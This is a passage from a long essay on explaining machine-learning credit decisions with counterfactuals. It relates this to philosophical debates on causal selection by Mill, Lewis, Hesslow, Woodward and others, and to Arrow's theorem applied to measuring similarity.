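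The shortest line to a straight boundary meets it at a right angle, so the two changes are in the same proportion as the weights of the two features. Here 0.45 / 0.72 is about 0.625, so €5,000 of income has the same effect as 0.625 of a year in the job, and a full year has the same effect as €8,000. The 8.6 months are therefore equivalent to about €5,750 of income, and adding the €2,250 gives €8,000. If the applicant knows the lender's scale and that its model is linear, she can work out from this one counterfactual that either €8,000 more income or one more year in her job would have been enough.

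More complex models would require many more counterfactuals, which competitors could gather by submitting invented applications. Complete lists would give competitors more information per application. Some applicants might also use the lists to improve their scores without becoming more likely to repay. A lender has a legitimate interest in preventing this, but it may use the same argument to protect a model that discriminates. Showing the complete list to a court or regulator, but not to every applicant, would reduce such misuse without letting the lender hide discrimination.

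### Summaries that leave nothing important out

A lender could list every feature that appears in at least one minimal change, without listing the combinations. This summary can't be longer than the model's list of features, however many counterfactuals there are. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) proves that exactly the same features appear in the sufficient reasons, so the lender would get the same summary by starting from those.

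If the applicant knows that the summary is complete, he can conclude that a feature missing from it didn't contribute to his refusal. He couldn't conclude this from a selected counterfactual. But the missing feature may have counted in his favour. For example, the 62-year-old's years with his employer appear in none of the minimal changes, yet he could still lose the loan by changing jobs. The lender would need to warn him separately about the values he has to keep.

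The summary also leaves out how the features combine. For the 62-year-old, it would list age, income, debt and contract, as a letter giving the principal reasons might. The lender could improve it by separating age, which would have been enough by itself, from income, debt and contract, which mattered only in combination. Features that are enough by themselves are easy to find when each feature has only a few possible values, because the lender can change one at a time and rerun the model. Adding "any two of these three" would make his summary complete, but for most models no rule this simple would work.

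Another option is to list every minimal change up to a certain size. With 20 features and a limit of two changes, at most 190 sets can be subset-minimal, and the table of averages suggests that the real number would usually be much lower. For the 62-year-old, this limit would include all four counterfactuals. For the applicant who needs any ten of 20 changes, the list would be empty, but he would at least learn that changing one or two features would not have been enough.

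Ignatiev and colleagues used a similar approach for images. They trained a model to distinguish real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones, then mapped every pixel that could flip a decision by itself and made a second map for pairs of pixels. Many of the single pixels were at the edge of the image. The program that generated the fake digits tended to leave a few grey pixels there, which were rare in images of real digits, and the model had learned to rely on them. The standard importance scores also highlighted the edges but didn't show why those pixels mattered. The map of single-pixel changes did, even though the researchers hadn't listed all the larger combinations.

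## What do philosophers say about choosing among many true explanations?

Philosophers debated selective explanations long before computer decisions needed explaining. An ordinary event depends on many conditions, but people explaining it usually name only one or two. Some philosophers think this choice concerns only how an explanation is delivered, meaning how much of the truth the speaker passes on and to whom. Others think it is part of the explanation's content, so naming a different condition gives a different answer, and perhaps a wrong one.

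### The whole cause

John Stuart Mill treated the choice of one cause among many as a matter of presentation. In *A System of Logic* (1843), he imagines a man who dies after eating a certain dish and would have lived if he hadn't eaten it. People will say that the dish was the cause, but his death may also have depended on his constitution, his health that day and perhaps even the weather. Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe's *Cause and Norm* (2009) quotes Mill's conclusion that the real cause is the whole set of conditions, and that people have "philosophically speaking, no right" to reserve the name for one of them.

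Mill called the usual way of choosing capricious. When a man slips on a ladder and falls to his death, people name the slip and leave out his weight, although he wouldn't have fallen without it. When an enemy surprises an army, they may name the sentry's absence from his post, which isn't an event. Mill accepted short answers, since a listener may already know the other conditions or have no use for them, but he rejected the idea that the chosen condition has a special status.

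Lewis points out in *Causal Explanation* that even the whole cause isn't unique. If the conditions at dinner were enough to kill the man, so were the conditions an hour later, when he had digested part of the meal. Someone who listed every condition at one moment would still have chosen which moment to describe. A follower of Mill could reply by including every moment, but then the whole cause would be everything that led up to the death, which is what Lewis starts with.

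### Information about a causal history

Lewis's example is a car crash. The road was icy, a tyre was bald, the driver was drunk, the corner was blind and another car was coming. Without any one of these, the crash would not have happened or would have been much less likely. Each of them has causes of its own, going back indefinitely. Lewis calls all this the causal history of the crash, and he argues that to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history.

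Suppose one person says the cause of a crash was the tyre, another the driver's drunkenness, and a third the bad upbringing that made him reckless. Lewis thinks all three could agree on the causal history and disagree only about which part matters most for some purpose, such as finding someone to blame or preventing the next crash. The birth of the driver's grandmother is also part of that history, but hardly anyone would have a reason to mention it.

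An explainer can also give information without naming a cause. In another of Lewis's examples, someone asks why a CIA agent was present when a politician dropped dead, and the answer is that it was a coincidence. The questioner learns from this that the recent causal history doesn't include a plot.

Lewis treats choosing among true explanations as part of the act of explaining, which can be done badly even when everything said is true. He says that telling someone about a causal history can go well or badly in the same ways as telling them about Melbourne's rail and tram network. The information may be false, too slight, already familiar, badly organised or about the wrong part, or the speaker may leave a listener's false belief uncorrected.

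One objection to Lewis's account is that it lets almost anything count as an explanation. In an old joke, a doctor explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which means a power to put people to sleep. Lewis replies that even this answer rules out the possibility that opium is inert and merchants secretly give each patient a real sleeping drug. He agrees that the answer is not very informative, but he refuses to draw a line between poor explanations and statements that explain nothing.

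### The ideal text

Carl Hempel, whose theory of explanation dominated the field in the mid-twentieth century, thought an ideal explanation was a valid argument from laws of nature and particular facts to the conclusion that the event took place. He compared a statement that merely names a cause to a note saying that treasure is hidden somewhere. David Lewis replies that explanatory information is more like treasure that a shipwreck has scattered over the seabed. Nobody will ever find all of it, but each coin is worth having and may help us find others.

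In *Probability, explanation, and information* (1981), Peter Railton kept Hempel's explanatory arguments but dropped the demand that anyone produce a complete one. According to Lewis's summary, the ideal explanatory text for an event consists of many such arguments, linked like the proofs in a mathematics textbook, where the conclusion of one becomes a premise of the next.

The text can also cover chance events. A radon-222 atom has a 50% chance of decaying within 3.825 days. To explain why a particular atom decayed in that time, the text would derive the 50% chance from the laws of physics and the fact that the atom was radon-222, then add that it did decay. Someone who says only "it was radioactive" gives a small part of this explanation.

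Here too, everyone who explains the event draws on the same explanatory text and chooses which part of it to convey. Railton and Lewis disagree mainly about what the text contains. Railton includes the laws, whereas Lewis thinks the information is about causes, although he doubts that anyone could learn much about causes without learning about laws, or vice versa.

Railton's text can settle which facts are relevant to an explanation even though nobody could write it. Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, describe how the philosopher Wesley Salmon used Railton's idea for this purpose. Salmon argued that a purely pragmatic theory can't account for objective relevance. His best-known opponent, Bas van Fraassen, held that context fixes what counts as an answer. If context alone determined relevance, a questioner who believed in astrology could make the positions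 of the planets part of the explanation of a death. On Railton's view, those positions would be irrelevant whatever the questioner believed, because they aren't in the text.

### The comparison in the question

Lewis also noticed that questions often contain a comparison. For example, someone might ask why he visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington. The answer is that Monash University invited him. His liking for places with good friends, good philosophy and plenty of trains was also among the causes of his visit. But he says it would be the wrong answer to this question, because it would equally have been among the causes if he had visited any of the other cities.

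In *The Problem of Causal Selection* (1988), the Swedish neuroscientist and philosopher Germund Hesslow based the choice of explanation on comparisons between objects. In his view, a request for an explanation involves an object, the property to be explained, and a reference class of other objects that lack the property. The right condition to pick is one that the object has and the reference class lacks, and that explains why only the object has the property.

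Suppose a mutation in fruit flies stunts their wings if they develop at 22°C but not at 32°C:

| Fly | Mutation | Temperature | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 22°C | Short |
| B | No | 22°C | Normal |
| C | Yes | 32°C | Normal |
| D | No | 32°C | Normal |

Fly A has short wings because of the mutation and the temperature together, and Mill would say that neither is more truly the cause than the other. But if we ask why A's wings are shorter than B's, the answer is the mutation, because both flies grew up at 22°C, and if we ask why they are shorter than C's, the answer is the temperature. A geneticist and someone studying the effects of heat could give these two answers without disagreeing.

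The same idea removes much of the caprice Mill complained about. On other days the man ate different food and lived, so compared with those days, the dish made the difference. If we instead compare him with guests who ate the same dish and survived, the difference lies in his constitution. Hesslow thought many of the rules philosophers had proposed for choosing causes, such as picking the abnormal condition or the most recent one, amount to different choices of comparison. Someone who names the most recent condition is comparing the object with itself a little earlier.

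On this account, the complete question determines which causes correctly answer it. Someone who answers the question about A and B by naming the temperature is mistaken, even though the temperature helped cause A's short wings. Lewis's remark about the wrong answer suggests that he would agree about such questions. He differs in thinking that people can also ask why something happened without comparing it with anything.

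Lewis argues from chance events. Suppose two radon atoms are in identical conditions and only one decays this week. Nothing explains why that atom decayed rather than the other, because there is no relevant difference between them. Yet Lewis thinks people are right to explain chance events, so some explanations must answer questions that involve no comparison. One possible reply, based on Hesslow's account, is that the question implies a different comparison, such as with a stable lead atom. Being radon explains why the first atom decayed and the lead atom did not.

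A more serious objection is that Hesslow has only moved the arbitrary choice from the answer to the question, since somebody still has to decide whether to compare fly A with B or with C. Hesslow could use a reply that Woodward gives in *What Explains Causal Selection?*. People with different interests ask different questions, but once someone has specified a question, an answer to it can be objectively correct or incorrect.

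This works only if the question is specific enough. Fly A differs from D in both the mutation and the temperature, and changing either would have given it normal wings, so the comparison doesn't settle which of the two to name. The questioner could compare A with B or C instead, but someone who asks only "why are this fly's wings so short?" leaves the choice to the person answering.

### Pens, drugs and wires

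People often answer such open questions by picking out whatever was abnormal. Hitchcock and Knobe report an experiment by Knobe and Ben Fraser in which participants read about a receptionist in a philosophy department who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take the pens and professors are supposed to buy their own, but both groups usually take them. One morning Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen. Later, the receptionist needs to write down an important message and has no pens left.

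Each participant rated one of two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average rating was 5.2 for the statement that Professor Smith caused the problem and 2.8 for the statement that the assistant caused it. The receptionist would have had a pen if either of them had not taken one, so the two actions stand in the same causal relation to the problem, but only the professor had broken a rule.

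Hitchcock and Knobe explain this by saying that when something abnormal happens, people think about how things would have gone if something more normal had happened instead. People readily imagine a professor following the rules, but rarely imagine an assistant not taking a pen she is allowed to take. "Normal" covers both what usually happens and what ought to happen, and Hitchcock and Knobe think people combine the two into a single judgment.

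They also defend the habit of naming the abnormal condition as the cause, because it directs attention to something worth changing. Suppose a journal sends a paper to a reviewer who rejects it for using the word "and" more than three times on a page. The rejection could have been avoided if the author had used the word less often or the editor had chosen another reviewer. Choosing another reviewer is the better lesson for next time, because few reviewers share this obsession.

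The participants may simply have been blaming the professor. To test this, Hitchcock and Knobe gave 3,422 people, including 327 philosophers, two stories in which nobody deserves blame for the outcome. In one, a hospital patient can receive a drug only if both a pharmacist and a doctor sign the request. The doctor signs even though hospital policy forbids this use of the drug, and the patient recovers. In the other, a machine short-circuits when two wires touch the battery at once, and only the black wire is supposed to touch it.

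| Story | Candidate that broke a norm | Candidate that didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | Doctor: 3.9 | Pharmacist: 2.5 |
| Machine | Red wire: 4.9 | Black wire: 2.7 |

The participants again favoured whatever had departed from the norm, even when the outcome was a recovery, for which no one would be blamed, or the possible cause was a wire, which can't be blamed. The philosophers showed the same pattern. These results are good evidence that blame isn't the whole explanation. But the doctor's average rating of 3.9 is just below the middle of the scale, so on average people didn't agree that the doctor caused the recovery. They only disagreed less strongly than they did about the pharmacist.

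Hitchcock and Knobe accept Mill's equal treatment of conditions as a description of what they call causal structure, meaning all the facts about what depends on what. But they think selecting among conditions is part of the ordinary concept of a cause. On their view, a judgment about norms is part of what makes it right to say that the professor caused the problem. The concept's usefulness explains why people have it, but isn't one of the criteria for applying it.

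Joseph Halpern and Hitchcock turned this idea into a formal theory in *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013). They rank possible situations by how normal they are. For each candidate cause, they find the most normal situation that shows the outcome depending on it. The more normal that situation is, the better the cause, so being a cause becomes a matter of degree. A morning when only the assistant takes a pen is more normal than one when only the professor does, so the professor's action ranks higher. Mill could accept the ranking as a description of how people talk, but would deny that one action was more of a cause than the other.

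### When either cause would have been enough

People don't always pick the abnormal condition. In all three stories, the outcome needed both conditions. When either would have been enough by itself, according to Woodward, experiments show that people favour the more normal one. Suppose a motion detector goes off when anyone enters a room, and two people walk in together. People are more inclined to name as the cause the person who comes in every day than the one who hardly ever does.

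Woodward discusses a formula by Thomas Icard and colleagues that fits both patterns. It gives a condition *C* the score

P(*C* absent) × necessity + P(*C* present) × sufficiency

Necessity is the probability that removing *C* would have prevented the outcome. Sufficiency is the probability that introducing *C* would have produced it. The formula weights necessity by how often *C* is absent and sufficiency by how often *C* is present, as though people imagined *C* absent or present as often as it normally is and then checked what followed.

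Suppose that one condition is present 10% of the time and another 80%, and that both were present on this occasion:

| Condition | Score if the outcome needs both | Score if either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Rare (10%) | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Common (80%) | 0.28 | 0.80 |

When the outcome requires both conditions, removing either would prevent it, so each has a necessity of 1. The common condition is usually present, so the rare condition has a sufficiency of 0.8 and a score of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98. When either condition is enough, removing one changes nothing because the other is still there, so necessity is 0. Sufficiency is 1, and the score equals how often the condition occurs.

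These regular patterns count against Mill's claim that selection is capricious. Woodward thinks selection often serves a purpose that many people share, such as finding the best place to intervene. He adds that people don't always select in the way that purpose requires, and that the formula fits most but not all of the evidence. Franklin-Hall, in *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy*, also rejects the view that only a pragmatic account of selection is possible. She proposes that a good explanation balances abstraction (leaving out detail) and stability.

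### How many questions an answer covers

Woodward's account of explanation starts from what a person can do with it. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), he argued that an explanation answers "what-if-things-had-been-different questions" by showing how the outcome would have been different under other conditions. These questions are about interventions, which are changes that someone could at least in principle make to one condition without disturbing the others.

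Take a block sliding down a slope. Its acceleration is

*a* = *g* sin *θ* − *μg* cos *θ*

where *θ* is the angle of the slope, *μ* measures the friction and *g* is the acceleration of a falling object, about 9.8 m/s² on Earth. With a 30° slope and friction of 0.2, the block accelerates at 3.2 m/s². The formula also shows that it would have accelerated at 1.5 m/s² on a 20° slope, and at 4.9 m/s² on the original slope without friction.

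Woodward and Hitchcock argued that one explanation is deeper than another if it answers a wider range of questions about what would have happened under different conditions. "The block slid because the slope was steep" and "the block slid because the surface was slippery" are both true, but each answers questions about only one condition, while the formula answers questions about both conditions in any combination. Adding Newton's law of gravitation, which gives *g* in terms of the Earth's mass and radius, extends the explanation to the Moon, where the same block on the same slope would accelerate at only 0.5 m/s².

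Selection therefore affects the content of the explanation. Someone who hears only about the slope knows something true, but has a shallower explanation than someone with the formula. Lewis also holds that a listener who learns more about the causal history understands the event better. But he counts any information about that history, whereas Woodward counts answers about what would have happened if things had been different. A long list of the block's earlier positions would add to the history without providing any such answers.

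Woodward and Hitchcock measure an explanation's range by how many changes to the particular object, such as this wire or this block, it can deal with. Covering more objects doesn't increase its range. "All metals conduct electricity" covers more objects than "copper conducts electricity", but it is hardly a deeper explanation of why a certain copper wire conducts.

A second objection, from *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025), is that interventionists like Woodward tend to defend their account by pointing to the usefulness of causal information, yet leave pragmatic factors, such as what the asker wants to know, out of the account itself. Someone who asks why the block slid today may only need to hear that a colleague oiled the slope, and the formula doesn't contain that fact.

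In his later work on selection, Woodward accepts that pragmatic factors play a role. He argues that there is no single concept of cause, and that different causal claims answer different questions about the same structure, so selection is part of the content of only some of them. For example, norms and frequencies matter when we ask which condition would have been best to change. But how strongly a poison affects those who swallow it doesn't depend on how many people do.

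Woodward's view would answer a worry that Bebb and Beebee describe in *Causal selection and egalitarianism*. Many philosophers think that if an email depended on both its author pressing "send" and the laptop's power supply, both were equally its causes. But if a gardener, Jack, fails to water the plants and they die, people say that his failure killed them, and they don't say the same of the Queen, who also failed to water them. If people are right about both Jack and the Queen, causation seems to depend on human rules about whose job it is to water plants. On Woodward's view, those rules matter to the question people are asking about Jack and the Queen, but whether the plants depended on water is a separate question.

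Woodward supports the distinction with a case in which norms and frequencies don't seem to matter. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. People say Suzy's rock was the cause, and Woodward expects them to say so whether she throws rocks every day or has never thrown one. He cites unpublished experiments with simulated collisions, in which participants gave the cause that got there first the highest possible rating and the other zero, however often each occurred.

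## Is choosing one counterfactual a practical matter or a defect in knowledge?

The same disagreement has arisen over model decisions. Suppose the lender again tells the 62-year-old only that he would have got the loan with no debt and a permanent contract. On the pragmatic view, he now has a true explanation, and the remaining issue is how well it suits him. On the epistemic (knowledge-based) view, he still doesn't know why the lender refused him, however well it suits him.

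### Selection as ordinary explaining

The pragmatic view starts from how people explain things to each other. Mittelstadt and colleagues build on a review of the social science on this by the computer scientist Tim Miller. They distinguish full scientific explanations, which cover the whole causal chain behind an event and show why it had to happen, from everyday ones, which give the reason a particular thing happened. They think people who want AI decisions explained want the everyday kind. Everyday explanations leave out most of the causes, so a lender who also leaves some out is doing nothing unusual.

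What to leave out depends on the listener. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh report Miller's view that a good explanation depends less on the most powerful causes than on the ones that surprise the recipient. A 62-year-old who already assumes that lenders prefer younger customers might learn more from hearing about his contract than about his age. The philosopher Andrés Páez adds that some situations call for a detailed account of the model and others for a rough one. Rune Nyrup and Diana Robinson also hold that explanation is relative to an audience and a purpose, a position they call explanatory pragmatism.

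In *Explaining Black Box Algorithms*, Watson (2021) gives different explanations to two people with identical medical data. Bert wants to lower his risk of diabetes without eating fewer carbohydrates, and Ernie wants to lower his without eating less fat. Watson's method therefore considers different alternatives for each of them and weights the features differently in the two explanations.

None of this requires anyone to say anything false. The 62-year-old has learned what the lender would have decided if he had had no debt and a permanent contract. On some accounts, any such knowledge is a small amount of understanding. A pragmatist can also point out that there is no neutral alternative to selecting, since even the complete list of subset-minimal counterfactuals depends on which features and new values the lender chose to consider.

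### What a single counterfactual lacks

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh accept that many counterfactuals give true reasons, but they think understanding takes more than knowing any one of them. Someone who understands a thing can answer important questions about it and grasps its core dependencies, perhaps along with some peripheral ones. For example, an apple falls from a tree mainly because ripening weakens the stem and the Earth pulls the apple down, though the moon's gravity has a tiny effect on the timing. Someone who knew only about the moon's effect would know something true but would hardly understand why the apple fell. Similarly, an applicant given a convenient counterfactual could learn a true reason for the model's decision without understanding the decision.

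Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, frames the complaint in terms of causes. A person has partial causal understanding of a model's output if she correctly identifies at least one of the inputs that caused it, and full causal understanding if she identifies all of them and no others. In his example, a bank gives Sara, a 25-year-old, three counterfactuals. From these she can tell that her income, savings and age affected the decision. The model also received her suburb, marital status and debt, but she can't tell from the counterfactuals whether those affected it too.

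Baron concludes that the usual methods can give people genuine information about causes but don't reliably give them all of it. He thinks this matters for anyone who may want to contest a decision. A challenge can be costly, and people can't tell whether they have grounds for one unless they know the explanation is complete. Finding it convincing doesn't help, because an explanation can be compelling just because it is familiar or offers a clear plan. For instance, the participants who advised internship applicants preferred counterfactuals even though these could make the applicants wait longer.

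Other critics want a general rule. According to Baron, Stefan Buijsman holds that an explanation needs a generalisation that connects causes to effects, as Woodward's theory requires. *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (2021) argues that a satisfactory explanation combines counterfactuals with a causal equation that supports them. For the 62-year-old, that equation is the lender's scoring formula: his 7 points plus 3, 2, 2 and 1 for the four changes. The counterfactual about debt and contract covers only one of the 15 possible sets of changes. With the equation, he can work out the decision for all 15 and see that changing debt and contract would have been only just enough.

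Few models have an equation this short. For a neural network, an explainer could fit a simple formula that matches the model for cases close to the applicant's. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that such formulas can mislead people who don't know where they stop working. They compare the formulas to Newtonian physics, which is good enough for most engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. The explainer also has to balance the formula's simplicity against its accuracy and the range of cases it covers. So a general rule, like a counterfactual, is an explanation the explainer has selected, though probably a more informative one.

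### Putting understanding first

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh propose an "understanding-first" approach, in which every decision comes with a counterfactual that gives the core reasons for it. The lender may add advice on what to change, but should call it a recommendation. They compare the core reasons to the rules of a game, which help a player more than instructions for one move.

On this approach, a core counterfactual may describe a change that no one can make. If the model learned to treat younger people differently, an explanation of the model has to consider how the decision would change if the applicant were younger. Finding the core is a separate task from conveying it. Experiments with users can show whether people understand an explanation, but not whether it contains the model's core reasons, so researchers need another test. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh don't provide one, but they suggest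 several features that might identify the core.

One is stability across cases. Researchers could collect counterfactuals for many applicants and look for features that keep appearing. This would show what the model usually relies on, but it could hide what was unusual about one person's case. Suppose the lender refuses 100 people, ten of whom are 60 or over. The other 90 are already under 60, so their explanations can't include that change, but most may include debt. The 62-year-old would then hear about his debt and not his age, which is what Sullivan and Kasirzadeh want to prevent. The same could happen to any minority that a model treats badly.

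Sparsity is another possible criterion, because a counterfactual that changes few features might apply to many cases. For the 62-year-old it picks out age, as they would want. For the 26-year-old widow in the census data, it picks out a capital gain of $8,614. Most people in that dataset have no capital gain, including most of the high earners, so its absence hardly explains why the model put her in the lower group. Sparser counterfactuals don't necessarily apply more widely either. Being under 60 is enough only for people with at least 7 points from everything else, while being under 60 with no debt is enough for people with 5.

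They also suggest closeness to the decision boundary, which they consider well grounded, though they admit that people dispute how to measure it. In a footnote, they agree with Morreau's argument in *It Simply Does Not Add Up* (2010) that there is no single objective way to compare overall similarity. They set this problem aside, but it affects more than closeness. If the debt counterfactual is more stable and the age counterfactual is sparser, naming one of them as core requires combining the two criteria into a single ranking, and Morreau's argument raises doubts about that too.

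### Can several measures make one ranking?

Many philosophers have assumed that the similarities and differences between two things combine into one overall degree of similarity. Lewis's account of counterfactuals depends on this assumption because it uses the most similar situations in which the "if" part is true. The search for a closest counterfactual also depends on it.

Comparing two candidates is easy if one is at least as close as the other in every respect, but most pairs aren't like that. The lender could let the majority of respects decide. Here are the 62-year-old's three two-change options, with some invented figures:

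| Changes | Distance from a real applicant | Total change in euros | Months of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| {income, debt} | 0.1 | 22,000 | 9 |
| {income, contract} | 0.3 | 10,000 | 12 |
| {debt, contract} | 0.5 | 12,000 | 5 |

{income, debt} beats {income, contract} on distance and months. {income, contract} beats {debt, contract} on distance and euros. But {debt, contract} beats {income, debt} on euros and months. Every option loses to one of the others, so none is closest. Majority voting can produce the same kind of cycle, and Morreau gives an example with this structure.

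The lender could instead rank the respects by importance and use each one only to break ties left by those before it. This always gives an answer, but any difference in the first respect then overrides the rest, however large the other differences are. Kroedel and Huber (2013), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Arrow*, imagine judging people's similarity to Julius Caesar this way. If noses came first, a stranger who resembled Caesar only in his nose would count as more like Caesar than Pompey was, provided the stranger's nose was a slightly closer match.

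Morreau argues that other methods do no better. He adapts a theorem about voting that the economist Kenneth Arrow published around 1950. Suppose a procedure takes a ranking of at least three candidates for each respect and combines these into one overall ranking. Kroedel and Huber state four conditions that it should meet:

- A candidate that is closer in every respect is closer overall.
- The overall order of two candidates depends only on how those two compare in each respect.
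- The procedure works for every combination of rankings.
- No single respect always prevails.

By Arrow's theorem, no procedure can meet all four conditions. The proof shows that the first three force one respect to prevail over all the others. If a candidate B comes either first or last in each respect, it must also come first or last overall. Otherwise, some candidate A would come ahead of B overall, and B ahead of some candidate C. We could then move C ahead of A in every respect without changing how either compares with B, so overall A would still come ahead of B, and B ahead of C. But C would also have to come ahead of A overall, because it is now ahead in every respect, which is a contradiction.

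Now suppose B starts last in every respect and moves to first place in one respect at a time. Overall, B starts last, ends first and is never in between, so it must jump from last to first when one particular respect changes. That respect also decides between any other two candidates. If it ranks A ahead of C, we can place B between them in this respect, first in the respects that changed earlier and last in the rest. Overall, A then compares with B as it did just before the jump, when B was last, so A comes ahead of B. B compares with C as it did just after the jump, when B was first, so B comes ahead of C. A therefore comes ahead of C overall, however the other respects rank them. A similar argument covers comparisons with B itself.

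### Would numbers help?

The theorem uses only rankings, which ignore the size of the differences. With numerical scores, {debt, contract} could make up for being less realistic by being much quicker. But this works only if a unit of realism is worth a fixed amount of speed. Morreau's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Arrow’s Theorem*, credits the economist Amartya Sen with showing that numerical measurements without such comparisons still lead to an impossibility. The lender's earlier choice between {age} and {income, debt} had this problem, because measuring plausibility in units a tenth of the size changed which one won.

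Morreau doubts that, for most respects in which things can be similar, there is a rate at which a difference in one offsets a difference in another. Suppose someone who resembles you gains a little weight. How much warmer or cooler would he have to become to be as similar to you as before? Morreau finds it hard to believe that this question has an answer. Kroedel and Huber reply that it has one, though a vague one. If the person was already much hotter than you and gained one kilogram, he would have to cool down only a little, but if he gained 100 kilograms, he would have to cool down a great deal.

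They get around the theorem by scoring each respect numerically, weighting the scores and adding them up. In their example, a university department hires Alice, who has published one book and 40 articles. Brenda has 40 articles and no book, and Charlotte has one book and no articles. If Alice had declined, Brenda would have got the job. In a second version, Alice and Brenda have only two articles each, and Charlotte would have got it instead. A book must therefore be worth more than two articles but fewer than 40, and any value in that range gives the right result in both versions.

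The weights in this example come from what the department cares about. The lender's scorecard also has weights, but using them to measure distance doesn't single out one counterfactual. The applicant was 3 points short of 10, so any set of changes that takes him to exactly 10 is 3 points from his actual case. Being under 60, {income, contract} and {debt, contract} all do this. The scorecard's weights rule out {income, debt}, which is worth 4 points, but leave the other three tied. To choose among them, the lender needs weights from somewhere else, such as the applicant's circumstances or a regulator.

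So even if Kroedel and Huber are right, a lender can call one counterfactual objectively the closest only if it is closest under every reasonable set of weights, and often none is. This doesn't make the counterfactuals any less true, because each one specifies what changes and what stays the same, and anyone with the model can check it without measuring similarity.

Some selections can still be better than others. We can check without weights whether a set contains an unnecessary change or one that would have been enough alone. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh could keep part of their proposal by requiring lenders to report every feature that would flip the decision if changed alone. That would cover the 62-year-old's age, though many decisions have no such feature.

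### Three questions for the lender

How much the choice matters depends on what the 62-year-old wants to know. Suppose he asks what he can change this year to get the loan. He can't change his age, and if his employer has frozen pay, he can't get a raise either. The counterfactual that changes his debt and contract is then the right answer, and Sullivan and Kasirzadeh would accept it as a recommendation. But the counterfactual has to be more than true. Because he asked what will work, the lender also has to warn him if changing employer would lower his score.

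If the applicant asks whether his age counted, the explanation about debt and contract doesn't answer him. The right answer is that he would have got the loan at 59, and this doesn't depend on his interests or on how much detail he likes. A pragmatist can agree, since the lender that talks about his debt has answered a different question.

A lender needs only one counterfactual to show that age counted, but showing that it didn't is much harder, which is why Baron asks for completeness. If the lender treats the model as a black box, it has to test every combination of the other three changes with and without the change in age, which takes 16 runs including the original case. With 20 yes-or-no features, it would take over a million runs.

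"Counted" can also mean two things. Baron adapts Woodward's definition, on which one variable directly causes another if changing the first could change the second while all other variables stay fixed "at some value", but he then takes this to mean their actual values. On that reading, only the applicant's age caused the refusal, because no other single change flips the decision. If the other variables can take any value, the applicant's contract counts as well. With no debt he would have 9 points, and a permanent contract would bring him to 10. So if the applicant asks about his contract, the lender should say that it made no difference by itself but would have mattered combined with another change.

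The two views differ clearly when he asks only "why?". A pragmatist would try to work out what he wants, while Sullivan and Kasirzadeh would tell him the core reason, which is his age. Either approach could fail him. A lender taking the pragmatic approach might assume that he wants advice, perhaps because that suits the lender, and never tell him about his age. If he hears only about his age, he may conclude that he can do nothing, although he could have qualified by paying off his debt and finding a permanent job.

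Hesslow's account helps explain why neither answer is simply correct. If we compare the applicant with an approved 59-year-old who has the same finances, the difference is his age. If we compare him with an approved 62-year-old who has no debt and a permanent contract, the differences are his debt and his lack of a permanent contract. The applicant doesn't say which comparison he has in mind when he asks "Why?", so the lender also chooses which question to answer.

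### When selection does no harm

Selecting one counterfactual is harmless if the applicant's question determines which one to give, the lender tells him the explanation is partial, and he can find out what it left out. If he asks what he can change this year, the right answer is the one about his debt and contract. But if the lender doesn't mention his age, he could assume it didn't matter. The lender can prevent this by adding that it listed only changes he can make and that his age also affected the decision. To learn more, he needs a way to test the effect of his age, such as submitting the same application with a different one.

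Sullivan and Kasirzadeh might object to that last part. They want researchers to stop building tools for exploring counterfactuals in real time, and they cite the interface from the Paris study as an example. They worry that people will search until they find an explanation they like, as in explanation hacking. This is a good reason to stop a lender from searching for a convenient answer before it replies, but a weaker reason to stop an applicant from testing other changes afterwards. The applicant may stop as soon as he has confirmed his suspicions, but he isn't controlling what anyone else gets to know.

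A more serious objection is that many applicants don't know what to ask. Someone who doesn't know that lenders score age won't ask about it, and good advice about his debt gives him no reason to. Disclosing that the explanation is partial helps only if the lender names the omitted factor that matters.

Conversation can help somewhat. In Watson's "explanation game", players together improve an explanation step by step, within limits on how much error, complexity and irrelevance the recipient will accept. Mittelstadt and colleagues also want interactive methods that let people discuss and contest decisions. But an applicant who thinks his age is irrelevant may steer the conversation away from it, and a lender that benefits from this has little reason to correct him.

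Having someone else ask on his behalf would be more reliable. A regulator could require lenders to answer a fixed list of questions with every refusal, such as whether a different age, sex or marital status would have changed the decision, and whether any other single change would have. If each feature has only a few possible values, this takes only a few extra runs of the model. The applicant would learn what role his age played without having to suspect it first, and the lender could still choose advice that suited him.

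A fixed list would still miss some things. If being under 60 were worth 2 points instead of 3, the lender could truthfully say that a different age alone wouldn't have changed the decision. But a 59-year-old with the same finances would have needed only one more change, while the 62-year-old needs two. Even if he received a sensible explanation about his debt and contract, and everything he heard was true, he wouldn't know that his age meant he needed an extra change, and he would have no reason to ask. In that case, selection does leave an important defect in what he knows. The regulator could add questions about pairs of changes, then sets of three, but each addition would bring the lender's answer closer to the complete list.
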